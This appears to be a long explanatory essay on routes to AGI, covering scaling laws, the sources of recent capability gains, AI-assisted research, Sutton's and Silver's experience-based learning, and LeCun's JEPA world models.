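| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 both outscore it. These figures fit the current-recipe claim much better than the claim that text prediction alone is enough.

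### The scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they fitted a formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. From their results, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants as $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

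Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The second term comes to 0.08 and the third to 0.16, for a total loss of about 1.94. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was four times as large but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its second term is smaller, at 0.05, but its third is 0.25, for a total of 1.99. The two models took about the same computing power to train, and Chinchilla also did better on most tests of ability. Developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

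The formula also predicts that the loss falls slowly. A model with ten times Chinchilla's weights and ten times its data would take about 100 times the computing power to train, and its predicted loss would be 1.81. The typical probability it gives the correct next token would be about 16%, compared with about 14% for Chinchilla.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fitted it badly. Their *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* kept the formula but raised $E$ to 1.82 and $b$ to 0.37. The loss still followed the same pattern, but with the new constants Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, and the estimated error left to remove above the floor falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Pachocki also says that nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's data. He expects progress on the loss to slow as models approach the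 floor, though he thinks each small gain will then mean a larger jump in ability.

Even a perfect scaling law would not show which abilities a model will have, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens don't depend on any particular skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a difficult calculation. A model that learns to do the calculation might raise the probability it assigns to that token from 1% to 90%. This would be an important new ability, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.000045, too little to notice.

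Abilities can also appear suddenly while the underlying skill improves smoothly. If a proof takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about one proof in 200. At 99%, it will complete about three in five. Pachocki accepts that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. The scaling law is good evidence that the next model will predict text better, but the belief that it will also be closer to AGI is based on what happened with earlier models.

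### Where the recent gains came from

Bigger computers explain only part of recent progress. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, also credits them with much of it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

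Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the contribution of algorithms. They first used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on $F$, the number of operations in its training, like this:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The constant $k$ measures how much extra computing power helps, and $b$ represents the quality of the training methods (it is not the $b$ in the scaling law). To estimate $k$, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which comes in several sizes trained in the same way. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, every year. The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year,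 which would mean better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the gain. But the estimate is very uncertain. The annual factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which generation of Llama they use to estimate $k$.

Patel gives most of the credit to data instead. By adulthood a person has heard and read perhaps 200 million tokens, while a leading model trains on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Developers also pay experts in one occupation after another to write examples and marking schemes. Patel notes that models with openly available weights are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Catching up should be harder if secret training tricks mattered most, but a rival can collect good training data by questioning a public model. This doesn't really contradict Ho and colleagues, who count better data as a better method in $b$. The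 reliance on data still matters for AGI, because a system that needs hundreds of experts to teach it each skill is not learning as a person does.

The source of the gains has also shifted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period must have come from later training and from models that reason in writing. Similarly, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So pretraining went through something like a plateau for almost three years, but capabilities kept rising because developers had found something else to improve.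 Since GPT-5.3 the loss has been falling quickly again. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of OpenAI's small test data, but he doubts it.

### An age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, thinks developers can no longer rely on scale. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said that 2026 would begin another age of research. He thinks making models 100 times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform what they can do. He also said that models generalise much worse than their test scores suggest, and that reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power for relatively little learning.

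This objection is serious because Sutskever helped start both the deep learning boom and OpenAI. The scaling law is not enough to answer it. A hundredfold increase in computing power lowers Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.81, but nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the result would be transformative.

Events since the interview have partly supported Sutskever's view. Research mattered a great deal in 2026, as Kaplan and McCandlish say, and Pachocki attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss that year mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. But the research improved language models instead of replacing them, and progress did not slow. Sutskever's claim about a hundredfold increase remains untested, since many of the year's gains came without one. His complaint about generalisation is stronger, because a model can improve on almost every test and still learn less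 from each example than a person does.

An age of research is a problem for the current-recipe claim only if the remaining weaknesses need a different kind of system.

### Could language models find the missing idea?

Some supporters also argue that even if today's models lack something essential, they may be able to discover it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at coming up with clever ideas. Pachocki saw a sudden run of results when OpenAI's models became good enough at mathematics, and thinks a similar run in pretraining research is conceivable as soon as 2027.

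AI already does a lot of the work at the leading laboratories. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers handed over.

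According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and for safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. A few researchers' recollections are weak evidence, but they bear directly on whether AI can contribute research ideas, and they suggest that it had begun to do so in at least one area.

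*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments, separately from whether they can program. Its eight tasks covered topics such as selecting pretraining data and making models resist hostile requests. The model being tested described an experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one for every participant, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. The model then chose its next experiment. Twenty-four human experts worked the same way, at least two on each task, with up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt.

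Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could reach the same score in less than half the chip time. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, but the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

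A missing idea would presumably have to be new, so Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None of these, and none of the human submissions, had a component that wasn't already in the literature. Of the human submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one of the parts. The test therefore shows that people and models can both do well on these tasks without inventing anything, not that models are less inventive than experts.

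The tasks were also easier than real research because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, though the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. Somebody looking for the missing ingredient of AGI would find it even harder to tell whether an experiment had worked, since researchers don't agree on a test for AGI.

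The broadest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined confidential data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's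 leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024.

McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR also found AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. For now, language models seem likely to shorten the search for a missing idea, while people still make most of the choices. If language models did find the idea, the resulting system might not be a language model. LeCun would then be right that AGI needs a different design, and Brockman would still be right that working on language models leads to AGI.

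### How long would a new paradigm take?

Scott Alexander argued in May 2026 that the delay could be short even if language models can never become AGI. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, bases this argument on applying Lindy's law to the time between major ideas in AI. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it already has.

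His numbers follow from a simple assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the interval between the last big idea and the next one. If the last idea is $A$ years old, the chance that the next arrives within $w$ years is

$$P(\text{wait} \le w) = \frac{w}{A+w}$$

The chance of an equally important idea within $w$ years reaches one half when $w$ equals $A$, the age of the last one. It reaches one quarter when $4w = A + w$, so that $w = A/3$. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017 and was nine years old when Alexander wrote. This gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen. Somebody who thinks AGI needs one more idea of this size therefore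 has reason to take seriously the possibility that it arrives before 2030 or soon after.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that another transformer will take more than 27 years to arrive, and that another deep learning will take more than 48. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula suggests, because the field has many more researchers than it used to and AI will increasingly help them. That is plausible, but it is a separate argument and depends on how good AI becomes at research.

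The calculation also assumes that the next big idea will be the one AGI needs. If only half of such ideas would supply the missing piece, the chance of getting it within three years falls from one in four to about one in eight. If AGI needs several new ideas, the wait is longer. But somebody may already have published the right idea, in which case the time to the next invention is the wrong thing to estimate.

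Developers would then have to make the idea work. Alexander says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models, but that laboratories could now give a promising design enormous computing power almost at once. This seems right for a design that runs on the same chips and learns from similar data. A system that had to learn by acting in the physical world might take longer, because more chips would not speed up physical events.

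Alexander's boldest claim is that if scaling stops working, laboratories will spend a few months trying existing alternatives, and progress will then continue at the old rate. The history of expert systems gives reason to doubt this. Their boom ended in the late 1980s, when neural networks already existed, but by Alexander's dates deep learning did not arrive until 2010. Another gap of twenty years looks unlikely, because researchers in 1990 lacked the data and computing power to make neural networks work well, and today's laboratories have plenty of both. But Alexander also expects laboratories to avoid new paradigms as long as scaling keeps working. If he is right about that, they will have done little of the work needed to switch within months.

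## The case for learning from experience instead of text

Two young companies have started work on systems that learn mainly by acting and observing the results. Rich Sutton co-founded one, and his former student David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, founded the other. Sutton and Silver believe a system trained on human text can't get far beyond what people already know, but one that learns from its own experience can. Their best evidence comes from board games.

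### Learning from what happens next

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the system an agent and its situation a state. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

If the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward counts for about 35% as much as one that arrives ten steps earlier. The value $V(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ under the agent's current policy.

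To measure that average directly, an agent would have to experience many possible futures. Temporal difference learning avoids this by using the fact that the return equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, $G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. An accurate estimate for one state should therefore equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The agent treats any difference between the two as an error and corrects its estimate.

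In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gives the example of taking a piece in chess. Suppose a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, with no discount, and the agent values its position at 0.50. It captures a knight and values the new position at 0.70. There is no reward yet, so the difference is 0 + 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. If each correction covers a tenth of the difference, the value of the earlier position rises to 0.52. Because the difference is positive, the agent also becomes more likely to capture the knight next time. It has learned from a single move, long before the game is over, because the result was better than it expected. If the new position had also been worth 0.50, nothing would have changed.

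### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon used this method to reach master level at backgammon by playing against itself. Sutton sees DeepMind's Go programs as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon with better search. The first of them, AlphaGo, began by imitating human games and then improved by playing itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

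AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through possible continuations, spending most of its effort on the promising ones. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses, so training adjusts the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network then makes the next search better. (Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero used temporal difference learning. Strictly, its network learned from the final result of each game, although the search does judge a position by the estimates for later ones.)

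Silver and Sutton (2025) write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaZero discovered fundamentally new strategies and changed how people play chess and Go. Sutton, a chess player, was struck by how patiently it gave up pieces for a long-term positional advantage. At least in these games, a system can surpass people without any human examples.

Board games suit the method unusually well, though. The rules gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator, in which it could look ahead without error and finish a game quickly. They also determined exactly who had won. Losing did no harm, so AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed. Because it played against itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was. In Go, even random play produces a winner, so there was something to learn from the first game.

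Few jobs are like this. Silver and Sutton accept that reinforcement learning did not carry over from simulators with one precise reward to open-ended problems, and that this is why most of the field turned to human text. Patel also objected that DeepMind trained a separate system for each game, a point he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Sutton answered that DeepMind hadn't been trying to build one agent for all of them, and that for a person, chess and video games are just different situations in one world. That is a fair defence of the idea, but not an example of one agent learning many unrelated things this way.

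### What Sutton thinks language models lack

Sutton told Patel that language models learn to mimic people. They learn what a person said or did next in a given situation, which he thinks is quite different from learning what happened next in the world. Patel objected that imitating trillions of tokens of text requires some model of the world. Sutton replied that the people who wrote the text had such a model and the network only copies them. This seems too strong, because much text describes what happened. To predict the end of a sentence about a glass that fell on a stone floor, a network has to predict what happened to the glass. But it learns this second-hand, and it can't try a different glass or floor to see what would happen.

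Sutton also thinks language models have no goal. He likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction has no effect on what comes next. Patel brought up the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seem to have had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is more like ordinary planning, in which the consequences follow from the assumptions, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions. His concession is a large one, because if reinforcement learning can give a language model a goal in mathematics, then starting with text does not rule out having goals. The remaining question is how many other kinds of work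 can supply a reward.

His next complaint is that a language model does not update when its predictions turn out to be wrong. If asked what a user will probably say next, it will give a sensible answer. But if the user then says something completely different, the model's weights stay the same, whereas a temporal difference learner would have adjusted its estimate. Patel pointed out that models often detect a mistake halfway through a problem and change their approach. That is true, but the correction lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context.

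Learning from experience matters most at work, where a new employee becomes useful by learning what particular clients want and how the company operates. Sutton believes the world is so much bigger than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything in advance, which he calls the big world hypothesis. He thinks an agent should learn such details on the job and store them in its weights. Patel agrees that the inability to learn this way is a serious problem. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), he describes an industry that builds practice environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or use Excel, and argues that this would be pointless if the laboratories were close to a system that learned as people do.

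### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton published their essay in April 2025, five months before the interview, and it is more favorable to language models. They describe an era of simulation, which produced AlphaZero, then an era of human data, in which AI gained breadth but lost the ability to discover things for itself. They expect agents in the coming era of experience to have both. Part of their argument is that high-quality human text is running out and doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved, while agents can keep generating new experience, which becomes more useful as they improve.

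"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Because it started with human proofs, it is better evidence for adding experience to human data than for doing without human data.

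Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of a series of short conversations. They want these agents to act on the world through computers and laboratory instruments as well as conversation, and to be rewarded based on the consequences. For example, the developers of an assistant that invents cake recipes could ask an expert to rate each recipe by reading it, or they could ask someone who ate the cake. Both methods use human opinion, but only the second measures the recipe's results. If the expert underrates an unusual recipe that would have tasted good, an assistant trained on the expert's ratings will learn to avoid it. Silver and Sutton conclude that training on such advance judgements limits what an agent can achieve.

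"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes a similar point about reasoning. An agent that had learned to think from human examples 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that had learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. The paper is right that people got past each of these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world, although those people had usually read their predecessors first.

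The ceiling they describe is for systems that learn only from human data. OpenAI's language models have since produced new results on open problems in mathematics, but those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so the results fit the essay quite well. They fit less well with Sutton's argument in June 2026, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and is therefore incapable of real discovery.

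### OaK

Sutton proposes an architecture called OaK, for Options and Knowledge. An option is a course of action that lasts for many steps, such as walking to the kitchen. It includes a rule for what to do along the way and a condition for stopping. The knowledge is mostly about where each option leads.

In Sutton's outline, the agent first picks out features of its experience that might matter, such as being indoors or holding a cup. It sets itself the task of bringing each feature about and learns an option that does so. Then it learns to predict the option's results, and it plans by combining such predictions. Sutton mentioned that people have abstract models of things like Patel's journey from California to Edmonton. A person can plan that trip as a taxi, a flight and another taxi without thinking about each footstep. The features that help with planning guide the agent's search for new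 ones, so nobody has to type in the concepts, as Cyc's builders did.

The design also addresses Patel's worry that a reward is only one number and can't convey everything a person learns in a new job. Sutton's agent learns its policy and value estimates from reward, but it learns its model of the world from everything it senses, by checking its predictions against what it observes.

In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build such an agent. They want algorithms that "learn in real time without storing or replaying data", according to The Indian Express's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*. Their long-term target is an agent with a trillion adjustable parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

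OaK is still a research plan. It needs a network that can keep learning for years, but today's networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas before it can support his larger aims. He and Javed are optimistic about finding them, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes the view that this kind of forgetting is "totally curable". But forgetting is a problem for neural networks in general, so for now it limits Sutton's approach at least as much as it limits language models, which can do a lot of useful work with fixed weights.

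### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the purest test of the idea. It plans to build a "superlearner", a system that discovers all its knowledge, from basic movements to scientific breakthroughs, through its own experience. Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the superlearner will use no pretraining.

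The London company has no product, but in April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. This was Europe's largest first funding round, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. The company made a deal with Google Cloud for computing power in June, and by September it had hired six more people as cofounders. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

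Ineffable had no publicly reported results by early December 2026, which is not surprising for a company less than a year into its work. Its funding shows only that investors trust Silver's record. If a superlearner acquired broad abilities without human text, that would settle much of the argument in Sutton's favour. The strong form of the proposal, which uses no text at all, has so far succeeded only in narrow tasks, mostly games and simulations.

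### Is human text a bad place to start?

Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025). He accepts that language models have real gaps, including the lack of continual learning, but thinks they are a good starting point for a system that learns from experience. He compares pretraining to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step toward whatever comes next. He also denies that imitation and reinforcement learning are different in kind. In the interview, he had described pretraining as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model predicts a token and then gets feedback on whether it was right.

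The mathematics partly supports him. Imagine a model that learned the next token by real trial and error. It draws a token from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the token matches the text. If the correct token is $x$, the model draws it with probability $p(x)$, so the average change in its weights is

$$\Delta\theta \propto p(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x)$$

Pretraining changes the weights in proportion to $\nabla_\theta \log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Trial-and-error learning changes them in the same direction, but its step is smaller by a factor of $p(x)$. For a token the model considers a one-in-1,000 possibility, pretraining is 1,000 times faster, because the model doesn't have to wait for a lucky guess. Patel's comparison leaves out that the model's guess in pretraining doesn't change the rest of the text, so the model never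 finds out where its own choice would have led.

Without imitation, a learner may never get started. Suppose a correct answer consists of 20 particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. An agent choosing tokens at random would produce it about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. A superlearner would have to find an easier path to such an answer, with rewards along the way, as AlphaZero did in progressing from random moves to expert play.

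Sutton told Patel that a starting point has to be a first guess about some truth, and that a system without a goal has no truth to guess about. This objection is much weaker once developers give the system a goal by adding a reward. His historical objection, from "The Bitter Lesson", is stronger. He agrees that starting with human knowledge need not do harm in principle, but says that in practice it always has, and speculates that this is because researchers become attached to it.

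AlphaGo Zero is his best case, since DeepMind got a stronger player by leaving out the human games. But AlphaGo had learned from human games and still beat Lee Sedol, so starting with them may have slowed it down but didn't keep it at a human level. AGI only has to match people, so comparing AlphaGo with human players is more relevant to reaching AGI than comparing it with AlphaGo Zero.

Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that nobody shows babies how to move their eyes or wave their hands, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could figure out on their own how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders.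 Sutton agreed about the seals but said such copying is a small addition to trial and error.

The common definitions of AGI mostly require abilities squirrels lack, such as mathematics and skilled office work, and people learn those largely from other people, which supports Patel's position. But Patel himself found it odd that AI can solve hard mathematical problems yet lacks continual learning, which every mammal has. Someone who expects the remaining gaps in AI to be abilities all mammals share has good reason to study squirrels.

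### Who supplies the reward?

The rules of Go define winning, but nothing similar defines a good novel or a sensible reorganisation of a hospital. Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of measurable signals, such as costs, exam results and energy use, and that an agent can combine them to suit its user. If a user asks to get fitter, a second neural network could turn heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one reward. The user would then say how satisfied they are and the system would adjust the mixture, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of learning. For instance, if the score keeps rising while the user feels exhausted, the system could give more weight to sleep.

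This is a reasonable design, but it brings back some of the dependence on human judgement that the essay meant to avoid, although people now judge results instead of proposals. The feedback can also be wrong, and *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post on the essay, notes that misleading feedback could make a badly chosen reward worse. Silver and Sutton themselves say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. An agent that optimises hard for a slightly wrong reward is a standard example of Goodhart's law.

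Some rewards also come very late. Patel asked about a founder who might wait ten years for a start-up to pay off. Sutton said that temporal difference learning was designed for this problem. Each sign of progress raises the founder's estimate of success, and that increase reinforces whatever caused it. But accurate estimates are hard to get. AlphaGo Zero could check its estimates against millions of finished games, while a founder may learn the final outcome of only three or four companies. Sutton would reply that the agent can learn most of what it needs from ordinary observations along the way. This requires applying lessons from one situation to others that only partly resemble it, and Sutton told Patel that no existing method is good at this.

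### Trial and error outside a simulator

Physical trials are slow. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a one-hour experiment, a single robot would have needed about 560 years. Sutton points out that digital agents can share what they learn, so that all the others can start from what one has learned. He thinks this would save far more than learning from people does. A thousand robots working in parallel could finish those experiments in about seven months, provided that what they learn can be combined cleanly. But some experiments can't go faster. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs real trials, however good the AI that designed it, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI that improves itself.

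Mistakes outside a simulator also do damage. An agent learning to prescribe drugs, for example, can't be allowed to discover lethal doses by giving them to patients. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that agents that reason in non-human ways may be harder to understand. They also argue that continual learning could make agents safer, because an agent could work around broken equipment, or detect that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it. The second benefit depends on the agent's reward taking people's distress into account.

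Sutton would probably answer the danger by pointing to the agent's model of the world, which lets it reject an action without trying it. But the model must already be right about that action. According to the big world hypothesis, no simulator is complete, so the agent can't learn everything it needs safely in simulation either. Human text records many people's fatal mistakes, and a system that has read about them can know that a dose is lethal before it treats its first patient.

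## The case for world models, and how language models fare with the physical world

Sutton's agent would learn its model of the world mainly by acting in it. Yann LeCun wants a system to learn most of its model by watching, as babies do before they can crawl, and then use it to plan. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) advises researchers to use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result, and tells anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. He rejects the term AGI because he considers human intelligence highly specialised, but he has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people.

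"World model" has several meanings. *From language models to world models*, an article from the French data protection authority (CNIL), connects the term with both LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs works on what she calls spatial intelligence. LeCun's definition is fairly strict and excludes video generators because they fill in every detail.

### What text leaves out

LeCun (2024) argues that most human and animal knowledge is non-verbal. A cat can plan a complicated jump without knowing any words, and a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without practising. AI systems can pass the bar exam and win medals in mathematics, yet in 2026 LeCun was still asking where his domestic robot was. This pattern, in which tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa, is called Moravec's paradox.

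LeCun's favourite example is driving. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) pointed out that the best self-driving systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples and still drove less reliably. LeCun's point is that the teenager already knows a lot about the physical world. After nearly 90,000 waking hours, a 17-year-old knows that a car doesn't vanish when it passes behind a lorry, so only the controls and the rules of the road are new. This is a good argument for learning a general model first, but it doesn't show that the model has to come from video. A language model also learns a great deal before it learns any particular job. Self-driving cars have also improved since 2022. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, though only in areas the company has prepared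 for, and after far more than 20 hours of practice.

LeCun also compares amounts of data. A typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

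By this count the child has taken in slightly more data than the language model. Patel counted words instead and found that a leading model gets at least 50,000 times as many as a person. The counts are compatible, and together they suggest that people manage with so few words because they learn so much in other ways.

But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is almost identical to the next, while a page of text may sum up years of observation. Children born blind receive none of LeCun's visual data and still learn to talk and reason, so they can evidently learn enough from touch, hearing and conversation.

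Developers now also train language models on images and sound. LeCun responds that these models learn by predicting the data itself, a method that suits text but not video.

### Why LeCun doesn't want to predict pixels

A video shows a pencil balanced on its point, equally likely to fall to the left or the right, and a network has to predict each pixel of what follows. Its penalty is the square of its error. If a pixel has equal chances of being 1 (black) or 0 (white), a guess of 0.5 always gives a penalty of 0.25, while a guess of 0 or 1 gives an average penalty of 0.5. The network therefore does best by predicting a grey blur of both pencils, which matches neither possible outcome.

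A language model avoids this problem by giving every possible next token its own probability. That is practical for about 50,000 tokens, but nobody could list all the possible next frames of a video. LeCun concludes that generative models "do not work" for images and video.

This is wrong as a statement about producing video. Modern generators avoid the blur by choosing one sharp possibility at random, and *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) mentions a system that produces high-definition video in real time. LeCun's argument about planning is better. A robot picking up a cup doesn't need to predict the grain of the table or the leaves moving outside the window, but a generator uses most of its computation on such details.

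### How a joint embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its first part is an encoder, a network that turns an observation, such as a video frame, into an embedding, which is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The second part is a predictor, which works only with embeddings.

To learn from ordinary video, a JEPA encodes a clip with parts of it hidden and tries to predict the embedding of what is missing. To learn about actions, it encodes the current frame, and the predictor uses this embedding and the robot's action to predict the embedding of the next frame. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the training loss in a compact form, here slightly simplified:

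$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert P(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

$E$ is the encoder, $P$ the predictor, $o_t$ the observation at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action. The first term is the distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. No one specifies which details matter, but if the encoder includes the exact position of every leaf, the predictor will keep getting their positions wrong, so the encoder can reduce the loss by leaving them out.

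The encoder can fully satisfy this incentive by giving every frame the same embedding, which makes prediction perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse, and the second term, $R(E)$, is meant to prevent it. One version of the term, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings toward a bell-curve distribution with equal spread in every direction. Identical embeddings have no spread, so they receive a large penalty. An older remedy, distillation, uses a slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the targets. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, acknowledges that researchers don't completely understand why distillation works.

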